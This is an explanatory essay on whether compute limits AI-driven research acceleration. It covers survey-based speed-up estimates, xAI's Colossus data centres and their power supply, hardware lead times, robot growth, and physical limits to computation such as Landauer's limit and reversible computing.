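OpenAI also asked its research staff what share of their team's compute they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents and, separately, what share of its people. The median answers were 30% of the compute and 40% of the people. Since staff would give up a smaller share of compute than of people, compute seems to be somewhat scarcer.

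The same answers give a rough upper limit on how much the agents speed up a team's work. Losing 30% of its compute should slow a team by no more than 30%. If losing the agents would be equally bad, a team without them would work at no less than 70% of its present pace, so the agents make it at most 43% faster (1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.43). This limit is far below the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported, and also below METR's estimate for Anthropic. It rests on a hypothetical question to 101 people, who may have found it hard to imagine working without the agents or without that compute.

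### Google DeepMind and Jared Kaplan on compute

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

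In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. New ideas may be getting harder to find, so a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace steady. AI would then be a major factor in every gain even though progress wasn't speeding up. The interview may also reflect newer work than the October report. But the report included figures, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company that benefits from seeming to be ahead, so the report deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes newer data.

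DeepMind credited compute for its best result, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. His paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and outsiders have usually overestimated that number. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, likewise attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration to using compute more efficiently, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

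Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although Kaplan's figures might suggest that chips have become less important. Compute can still matter this much because researchers need it to find better algorithms. If a company uses nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues' source estimated for OpenAI in 2024, then a model trained with 10^26 operations also required 9 × 10^26 operations of experiments. A drop in the compute needed for training is weak evidence that researchers can do without those experiments.

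Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Kaplan was writing about how to measure progress if companies agree to slow down. If algorithms matter most, a limit on training compute would miss much of the progress, and measuring what models can do would make more sense.

### Is the loop strong enough?

A speed-up today does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam concluded that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His calculation used current data on the loop's strength and accounted for diminishing returns at every step, which would remain even if AI did all the research and coding.

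In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain produces a further gain that is a fixed fraction of its size. If the fraction is a fifth, a 10% improvement leads to another 2%, then 0.4% and so on, for a total of 12.5%. If it is a tenth, the total is 11.1%. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of three fifths gives 25%. The gains shrink towards zero in all three cases, but Naam's loop adds little to the original gain, while Cunningham and colleagues' more than doubles it. If the fraction were 1, the gains would never shrink.

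Naam supports the estimate with OpenAI's records. From January to July 2026, the agents finished at least 80% of research tasks unaided only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes or less. On METR's coding tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks that would take a person about three hours. In November, using newer data, Naam estimated that the longest real research tasks agents could complete at that rate would take a person 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google.

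However, an 80% success rate is a demanding standard. OpenAI's agents also finished nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Even an agent that fails half the time can save a researcher a lot of work if the researcher can check the result quickly and try again. The comparison with METR's tests is also uneven. METR bases its task times on programmers with general skills, and an expert at an AI company might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but points out that the gap is larger than tenfold.

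The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the most famous open problems in 2026. Both fields reward persistently trying many ideas. But checking an idea in AI research often takes a training run, which uses much more computing than checking a mathematical proof. AI research may therefore advance more slowly than mathematics when chips are scarce, even if the ideas are just as good.

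The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that self-improvement is real but loses something at each step. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, for three reasons:

- **Narrow goals.** Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's prediction error. A leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and Lambert reckons that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance.
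- **Too many similar helpers.** One researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think up useful tasks for 300. Copies of one model also tend to suggest the same ideas.
- **Competition for resources.** People decide which projects get money and chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems working alone.

Lambert illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can be divided among n agents, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, as in the earlier example, ten agents make the job 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, but no number of agents can make it ten times as fast. Lambert expects the final limits to be the judgement of the best researchers and the time needed for experiments. Extra chips would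 ease only the limit on experiments.

Naam makes a similar argument in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Experiments suggest that more agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the mathematics of fluids, is hard to reconcile with this view because many people credit it to a large group of agents.

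The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, draws the opposite lesson from the same year's evidence. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the author with the shortest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029. Their main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

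Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update, but writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that full automation of AI research in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about what happens after the first speed-up. If agents make research twice as fast but the speed-up never grows beyond that, the company in the opening example finishes its first doubling in six months instead of twelve, but whether later doublings get shorter still depends on how hard new ideas are to find. The forecast for 2027 makes more sense if each better model also increases the speed-up. METR's data support that possibility a little, since the speed-up was small until recently and has grown with the use of AI. But one year of growth at a company that was also buying chips is weak evidence about what would happen if chips ran short.

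### What would show that compute is the limit

A slowdown alone would not show that chips are holding research back, because poor judgement or a shortage of data could also cause it. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton University gave agents six days, compute and thousands of dollars of model use to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day, and they stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They lacked judgement, and a larger budget would not have helped. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that training data could run short before anything else.

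To tell these explanations apart, a company could record how long experiments that are ready to run wait for chips, and how many good proposals never run. If compute is the limit, the queue should get longer as agents write more code, and the pace of research should follow the number of chips instead of the number of agents. The company would also have to record how valuable the waiting experiments are, since agents can fill any queue with poor ones.

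A more convincing test would assign resources at random, as Whitfill and Wu propose. A company could give some teams 30% more chips and others 30% more use of AI agents, then compare their results after three months. If the extra chips helped a lot and the extra agents hardly at all, compute would be the limit. A chip shortage would not yet be limiting those teams much if the agents helped as much as the chips. The test would also have to include teams with unusually few chips, because an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would leave far less compute for each AI researcher than any team has today.

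## xAI's Colossus and how fast power and chips can be added

A company that runs short of chips can try to get more. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, added chips faster than almost anyone when it built its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The chips were running within months, but the second site didn't get a large grid connection until much later, and xAI had to generate its own electricity in the meantime.

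### From an old factory to a gigawatt

In 2024 xAI took over the shell of a disused factory and had its first group of GPUs running after 122 days. The first group at a second site, Colossus 2, took 91 days. Both figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale. SpaceX compares them with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty plot. The comparison favours xAI because the first site already had a finished building and both figures cover only the time to the first group of chips.

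Reports differ on how many chips Colossus has. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 GPUs. In January 2026, 24.kg's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений* reported that xAI planned to install up to 550,000 newer GPUs in Colossus 2, while Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* described those 550,000 as already in use. The first version is more likely, because in September Epoch AI estimated that the whole campus had 670,000 accelerators (Heffernan, *Musk and Colossus*, 2026), fewer than the 780,000 the two sites would have had if Colossus 2 had been full.

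Musk's power figures were also premature. In January he said that Colossus 2 alone had reached one gigawatt and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April. SpaceX's June filing listed about 1.0 gigawatt for both sites combined. The filing is the safer source because a company can be sued for misleading investors in its filings.

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 of these GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, with the capacity building up over May and June. By Epoch AI's count, that is about half of the campus. A company with enough money can therefore add hundreds of thousands of GPUs in about two months, if someone else has them to spare. Renting doesn't add to the world's supply of chips, though. After the first three months either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and an owner might want its chips back if it saw a tenant's AI start to improve very quickly.

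### Gas turbines instead of the grid

The local grid could not supply Colossus 2 in time, so xAI bought a mothballed power plant across the state line in Mississippi and brought in portable gas turbines. In January it was running seven 35-megawatt turbines. By July, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines in Southaven, totaling about 1,775 megawatts. Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reports that 69 was more than double the number the company had acknowledged. xAI also installed eight generators built from old aircraft engines, according to Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* (2026).

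Waiting would have cost more. Gaffney cites an estimate that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a one-gigawatt site loses close to $1 billion for each month it stands idle.

Mississippi had decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. People living nearby complained of exhaust and a constant drone, which a $7 million sound wall did little to reduce. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, arguing that xAI was running a power plant without a permit. The US Department of Justice then asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that closing the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security.

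According to reports in July, the company had agreed to remove the 69 turbines over the following year. It already had a permit for a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Campaigners appealed against that permit, but regulators upheld it in November (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). So far the disputes have changed which turbines xAI may use but have not shut down the data centre.

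The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the public utility that supplies the region, connected Colossus 2 to its grid at the end of November, about ten months after the data centre started up. Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt. TVA has not confirmed any figure, and the last approval it documented was for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

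### Why training makes power demand swing

During training, all the GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange their gradients at the same time. During the exchange, much of each chip is idle and draws less power.

If each of 100,000 GPUs draws 1 kilowatt while calculating and 0.4 kilowatts while waiting, and waits a fifth of the time, together they draw 88 megawatts on average. If they all worked on separate jobs, they would pause at different times, and the total would typically stay within 0.1 megawatts of that average. In a single training run they pause together, so demand drops from 100 megawatts to 40 and jumps back at every step. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports repeated swings of more than half of a data centre's rated server load within a second in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

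A gas turbine can't adjust its output as fast as the demand changes. When demand drops, it briefly produces too much power and its heavy shaft speeds up. When demand returns, the shaft slows down until more fuel reaches the burners. Each swing twists the shaft and heats or cools the blades, and enough swings can crack the metal. On a large grid, hundreds of generators share each change in demand, but a data centre that makes its own electricity has only a few dozen.

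*AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* (Malik, Bloomberg, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. One of them, who was not named, said that turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that batteries were then installed to protect them. SpaceX did not respond. The claim about Colossus rests on that one source, but the head of a hydrogen company said turbines had also cracked at much smaller data centres in Britain, and several people described broken cranks on small gas engines. Some of the people quoted sell equipment that smooths power, so they benefit if the problem looks serious.

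Batteries can fill the gaps, and they need little energy to do it. Supplying 500 megawatts for two seconds takes about 280 kilowatt-hours, roughly what four electric cars can store. But delivering it so quickly and so often strains the batteries, since there are more than 17,000 swings a day at one every five seconds. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, told Malik that some operators had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. In a larger set, each battery does less work. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 of Tesla's Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container, in a satellite image from July.

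Operators can also use flywheels, or capacitors, which store charge without the chemical reactions that wear out a battery. Or they can run pointless calculations on the GPUs during the pauses. That steadies the demand, but in the example it would raise electricity use by 14%, from 88 megawatts to 100.

If nobody smooths the power swings, they can spread to the grid and damage equipment elsewhere. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued a rare top-level alert in 2026 that required large data centres to respond by 3 August. Builders also lose time, as when the developer of a 2.67-gigawatt campus in Texas added engineering work that moved its scheduled first power delivery from 2027 to 2028.

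The doubling reported in DataCenter Dynamics' *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* may not mean that individual sites have become less reliable, because AI data centres have grown much faster than the number of failures. Uptime matters more here, and someone who finances data centres told Malik that some of them run only about 80% of the time. If the company in the opening example had the same trouble, its first doubling would take 15 months instead of 12. The downtime would slow the company for as long as it lasted, but engineers already know how to reduce it.

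### What every builder has to wait for

Few builders can copy xAI, because the equipment it used is now in short supply too.

| What a builder needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| High-end memory chips | 1 to 2 years |
| A working data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| A new transmission line | 4 to 8 years |
| A large gas turbine | 5 years |
| A 100-megawatt grid connection in Northern Virginia | about 7 years |

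All of these figures are from the IEA. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's April 2026 report, gives the waits for memory, transformers and turbines. The data centre figure comes from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The transmission line figure, which applies to advanced economies, comes from a 2025 IEA report. Soha quotes the seven years for Northern Virginia and adds that Mitsubishi Power, a large turbine maker, has no turbines left to sell until 2031.

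A data centre that makes its own power needs spare generators in case some fail or need maintenance. The IEA calculates that it has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction in the spring of 2026. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the wait for turbines gets longer as more builders generate their own power to avoid waiting for the grid. Generators made from old aircraft engines are a faster option. An analyst told Soha that they can get a data centre running within 24 months.

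Chip production also has bottlenecks. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The IEA expects the shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, is also scarce. SpaceX wants to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab, which aims to produce enough hardware each year to use a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power. As of June, the partners had not agreed on a specific factory, timetable or budget.

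Computing can grow quickly despite these waits, because a turbine that takes five years to arrive can still arrive this year if someone ordered it five years ago. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is a little over threefold a year. Long waits mainly prevent growth from speeding up suddenly, because nobody ordered the extra equipment years ago.

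Growth at this pace probably can't continue for long. Another tenfold increase would bring the total to 170 gigawatts in September 2028. The IEA expects all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of only 114 gigawatts. It says shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment lowered this forecast. Computing can grow faster than electricity use, because each generation of chips does more calculations per watt, but probably not three times as much every year.

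### Enough electricity, but not in the right place

The world as a whole is not short of electricity for AI. According to the IEA, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, which is 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 given in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). If data centres reach 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, they will add about 100 a year, while total consumption is growing by about 1,050 a year. A site like Colossus 2, running at 1.2 gigawatts all year, would use about 0.04% of the world's electricity.

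But that electricity has to reach one place in Memphis at every hour of the day. Engineers call power firm if they can count on it whenever they need it. Wind power isn't firm, because output falls when the wind drops. In Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*, Sampsa Samila, who studies AI and management at IESE Business School, said the shortage is of firm capacity "at the right place and the right time". In Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can supply at peak times. Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of a planned data centre at Loughton, near London, after the local utility said it could not provide enough power before the 2030s.

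More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). That is about 150 times the capacity of the 93 AI data centres, but the size of the queue is hard to interpret because it includes power plants and batteries that would add to the supply, and the IEA doesn't expect all planned data centres to be built.

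Training needs uninterrupted power less than most uses of electricity do because, unlike a hospital, a training run can stop and continue later from a checkpoint. The IEA recommends connecting data centres sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. If the company in the opening example had to switch off for 5% of the time, its first doubling would take about 19 days longer, a delay well worth accepting if the alternative is waiting years for a connection.

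### Money and local consent

Large technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected that spending to rise another 75% in 2026. The companies can no longer pay for all of it from their own funds, so the pace of building depends on whether lenders and investors expect AI to make money. SpaceX's AI business invested $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026 and took in $0.8 billion.

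Most of the money goes on chips. An early draft of SpaceX's filing said the first groups at Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, and Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* concludes that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month. The $2.7 million figure can't include the chips. Epoch AI's model puts the whole campus at $48.7 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt, which rent of $15 billion a year would take more than three years to cover. Investors who expect an intelligence explosion might pay almost anything, but until someone builds more factories, more money mostly moves a buyer up the queue.

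Local consent is getting harder to obtain. According to the IEA, communities are opposing data centre projects as concerns about electricity prices and the environment grow. DataCenter Dynamics reported in October 2026 that a senator in Virginia had proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on data centres.

Builders can respond to a local ban by going elsewhere, but few places have a spare gigawatt, so a ban in one of those places hinders them more than the town's size suggests. Local opposition doesn't always win, as Southaven shows, especially when the national government sides with the builder. SpaceX hopes to avoid neighbours and grids altogether by putting data centres into orbit from 2028. Its target of 100 gigawatts a year would require thousands of launches and about a million tonnes of cargo annually, whereas SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes in its entire history.

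### How much a more capable AI could shorten

A very capable AI could help with some of this almost at once. It could design a site, plan the construction, predict how a grid would respond to a new load, and schedule training to keep power demand steady. It could also direct human workers. Researchers at Forethought guess that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over, by making workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as well run, and by doubling the number of people in manual jobs. xAI took 91 days instead of the normal two years, which suggests that a good part of the usual time is due to organisation rather than physical limits. But a smarter AI can't make voters agree or bring forward a court date, and someone still has to build the turbines.

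The delay in getting better chips depends on what the AI improves. In Forethought's paper on the three feedback loops, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill write that a factory can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay. An advance in ASML's machines takes longer to help, because ASML has to build the new machines and chip factories have to install them. Either way, producing a large stock of the better chips takes many months, and new factories take years.

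The three authors expect AI to automate the fastest steps first and then use its new abilities to shorten the slow ones. They find it conceivable that chip production could eventually double in days, because fruit fly populations do, and each fly's brain is a small computer. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that a machine that can may take longer to make. The growth of fly populations is also little evidence of how quickly factories could multiply when they have to hold tolerances of a few nanometres.

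Robots might supply the labour. Researchers at Forethought estimate that once robots can do every physical job, their number could at first double in about a year, and they reach this figure in two ways:

- **Factories that build factories.** Each year, American manufacturers add value worth about half as much as their own buildings and machines. If they produced nothing but more buildings and machines, they could double their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
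- **Robots that pay for themselves.** A humanoid robot that worked as well as a productive person would earn back its own cost in about five months. Allowing for the other equipment it needs and for falling wages makes this one to two years, and removing the cost of human planning brings it back to about a year.

Later doublings could be faster, because things usually get cheaper to make as people make more of them. If three doublings halved the cost of a robot, the first three would take three years and the next three would take 18 months.

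Both calculations are rough averages, so they don't show how long the slowest part would take. A robot economy might need only months to double its stock of warehouses but years to get the machines that print chips. No existing robot can do every physical job, and the last doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

A doubling every year would also be slower than the growth of AI data centres today. That growth comes largely from redirecting existing money, factories and electricity to AI, which can't continue once AI uses most of what is available. After that, AI can grow only as fast as the industries that supply it, and robots would matter much more.

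### Five years of waiting in software cycles

Not every software improvement needs a new three-month training run. Suppose a company could complete a round of software improvement every four weeks, and that each round made its AI 10% more efficient. While it waited for new hardware, it would get this far:

| Wait | What might take this long | Software rounds | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
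| 3 months | First GPUs at Colossus 2 | 3 | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | First doubling of robots | 13 | 3.5 times |
| 2 years | Transformers | 26 | 12 times |
| 5 years | A large gas turbine | 65 | 490 times |
| 7 years | A grid connection in Northern Virginia | 91 | 5,800 times |

If the software loop can sustain such gains by itself, hardware ordered on the first day arrives too late to matter much. The accelerating company in the opening example would have completed two doublings and part of a third before its new transformers arrived, and in theory infinitely many by the time its gas turbine arrived.

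However, the gain from each round may fall below 10% if experiments run short of chips, and the company would then have to wait for hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a scenario like this, in which software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, after which progress slows and depends on better chips and new factories. The waits in the table would then limit how fast AI improves, at least until AI found ways to shorten them.

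The company could draw on chips and power plants that others ordered years earlier, which would still be arriving. At the recent rate, AI data centre capacity doubles about every seven months, which is faster than the company's first software doubling. If the company could buy its share of that growth, it would gain more from new hardware than from its own research in the first year. Software gains would overtake hardware gains only if software doubling times kept getting shorter.

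## The most computing that physics allows

Building more chips and power plants can increase computing only until it reaches the limits set by physics. In a 2025 Forethought paper, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that effective compute could grow by about 33 orders of magnitude before reaching those limits: 13 from better software, 6 from better chips, 5 from more energy on Earth and 9 from solar power in space. They call the paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods.

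### Rebuilding the estimate

The software figure starts from the human brain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, or 10^15 per second for 30 years. They expected a future model, GPT-6, to need 10^29. If each of its operations were as useful as one in a brain, matching the brain's efficiency would cut that number by a factor of 100,000, or 5 orders of magnitude.

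Software could also learn more efficiently than a brain does. People spend little of their lives on focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution could only produce brains made of living cells. Davidson guesses that improving on all this would add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The guess of 4 to 12 is the weakest step in the estimate, because its two ends differ by a factor of 100 million and no theory describes the best possible way to learn. The starting point has also moved. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only a hundred times the figure for a person. If those models are as good as the GPT-6 that the three authors had in mind, developers have already used up about three of the 13 orders of magnitude.

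Epoch AI estimates that current chip technology could become about 200 times as efficient, a little over 2 orders of magnitude. The larger figure of 6 orders of magnitude depends on how much heat a calculation has to produce.

The energy figure has three parts:

- **A larger share for AI.** In early 2025 AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%.
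- **More solar power on Earth.** Solar panels could raise the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together with the larger share, that is a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude.
- **Solar power in space.** Capturing everything the Sun emits would add a factor of a billion, or 9 more. (The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some two billion times what reaches the Earth.)

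AI has already used up part of the first increase. The 17 gigawatts of AI data centres that the IEA tracked would use about 0.5% of the world's electricity if they ran at full power all year.

The factor of 3,000 is more doubtful. World electricity use averages about 3.3 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much is nearly 10,000 terawatts. To supply that, solar panels that turn 22% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover almost half of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Panels on a tenth of the land would supply about 600 terawatts, which lowers the estimate by a little over one order of magnitude.

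### The least heat for erasing a bit

Landauer's limit is the least heat that a machine can release when it erases one bit of information at a given temperature. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that this produces heat because the laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. Some trace of the old value therefore has to survive. If it isn't in the computer's memory, it is in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

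The amount follows from four steps:

1. The entropy of a system that could be in any of W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. An unknown bit has two possible states and an erased bit has one, so erasure lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2.
2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2.
3. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that amount takes kT ln 2 of heat.
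4. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives the same figure.

To convert this into operations, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. An addition or multiplication takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses about 8 bits. They round this up to 10 bits to allow for the steps in between, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform 10^13 operations per joule and conclude that efficiency could improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

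Nvidia's peak ratings for 8-bit arithmetic suggest that 10^13 is somewhat too high:

| Hardware | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 700 W | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| B200 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 1,000 W | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | 1.2 × 10^18 | 227 kW | 5.3 × 10^12 |

The newest hardware reaches 10^13 only with 4-bit numbers. The physical limit is also higher for 4-bit numbers, because each operation loses fewer bits. Correcting the figure adds only about 0.3 orders of magnitude to the room for improvement.

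The assumption of 10 erased bits matters much more. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains a few hundred logic gates, and most of them lose information. If the circuit erases 300 bits per multiplication, the limit is 30 times lower.

A chip working at Landauer's limit would also be too unreliable to use. An energy barrier keeps each bit from flipping at random, and the chance that heat pushes the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. Keeping that chance below one in 10^15 requires a barrier of about 35 kT, which is 50 times Landauer's minimum. A conventional chip turns this energy into heat whenever it switches the bit.

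With both corrections, the limit falls to about 2 × 10^16 operations per joule, roughly 4,000 times what the Vera Rubin rack achieves. Conventional chips would then reach it after improving by about 3.6 orders of magnitude, rather than 6.5.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out the input from the output. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it gives 0, you can't tell which of three possible input pairs it received.

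Reversible computing avoids the loss by keeping the inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original values.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations can carry out any computation. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to return its memory to the starting state. In principle, it can recover the energy it used, much as an electric car does when it brakes.

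Copying the answer still requires blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine with a free, endless supply of blank memory could store information while releasing almost no heat. But someone has to prepare that memory, and clearing it for reuse releases the usual kT ln 2 of heat per bit, so the saving in heat is greatest when a long calculation has a short answer.

A reversible machine also has to run slowly to save energy. In a typical design, the heat per operation falls in proportion to the speed. Ten chips running at a tenth of the normal speed would do as much work as one chip at normal speed and release a tenth of the heat. A company short of electricity could gain a lot from this, but it would need ten times as many chips.

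Analogue computers may escape Landauer's limit in another way. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) describes a network whose neurons behave as if springs connected them. When the input changes, the network settles into a new resting position, which is the answer. Each input has only one such position, whereas a digital bit needs two stable states with a barrier between them. If the input changes slowly enough, the network returns all the energy that went into moving it.

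At the fastest useful speed, the energy needed is about kT for each neuron in the widest layer. Running a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, or about 10^10 weights, would take at least 4 × 10^−17 joules. A digital chip at the limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule would use over ten million times as much, because it has to multiply and add for every weight.

Learning takes more energy, because the network has to store its weights, and writing each one uses at least a few kT however slowly it happens. Deeper networks are also slower, because the time a signal needs to settle grows with the square of the number of layers. A network with 100 layers takes about 10,000 times as long as one with a single layer. Tkachenko tested the theory in simulations, and the comparable hardware he mentions includes an analogue processor with only eight cells. The physics allows large gains, but nobody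 has shown that a useful AI model could run this way.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even a computer that erases nothing. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can do at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all of its mass became usable energy, E = mc² would be 9 × 10^16 joules, which would allow at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

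Splitting the work among more parts would not raise the total, because each part would have less energy and run more slowly. The machine's memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. He gives a limit of about 10^40 operations per second for ordinary solid matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus.

10^40 operations per second is still about 22 orders of magnitude beyond a modern GPU, if we count each of the GPU's 8-bit operations as a few hundred logical steps. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off over a hundred times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. To avoid this, it would have to be almost perfectly reversible, erasing almost no bits.

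Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would also have to be almost free of errors. Correcting an error erases the wrong value, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Lloyd calculates that the computer could radiate this heat away only if fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even then, the power passing through it would be 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. He concludes that such a machine would have to run well below its maximum speed.

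For today's computers, this heat is negligible. A data centre that corrected a million wrong bits per second would have to release only 3 × 10^−15 watts of heat to do so. The chips that recheck calculations use vastly more power than that, so the minimum heat from correcting errors would matter only for machines far beyond any that exist.

### How much heat the Earth can take

The Earth can lose the heat from chips, and from all other energy use, only by radiating it into space. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. This heat has little effect on the climate. (Burning fuel warms the planet mainly through the greenhouse gases it leaves behind.)

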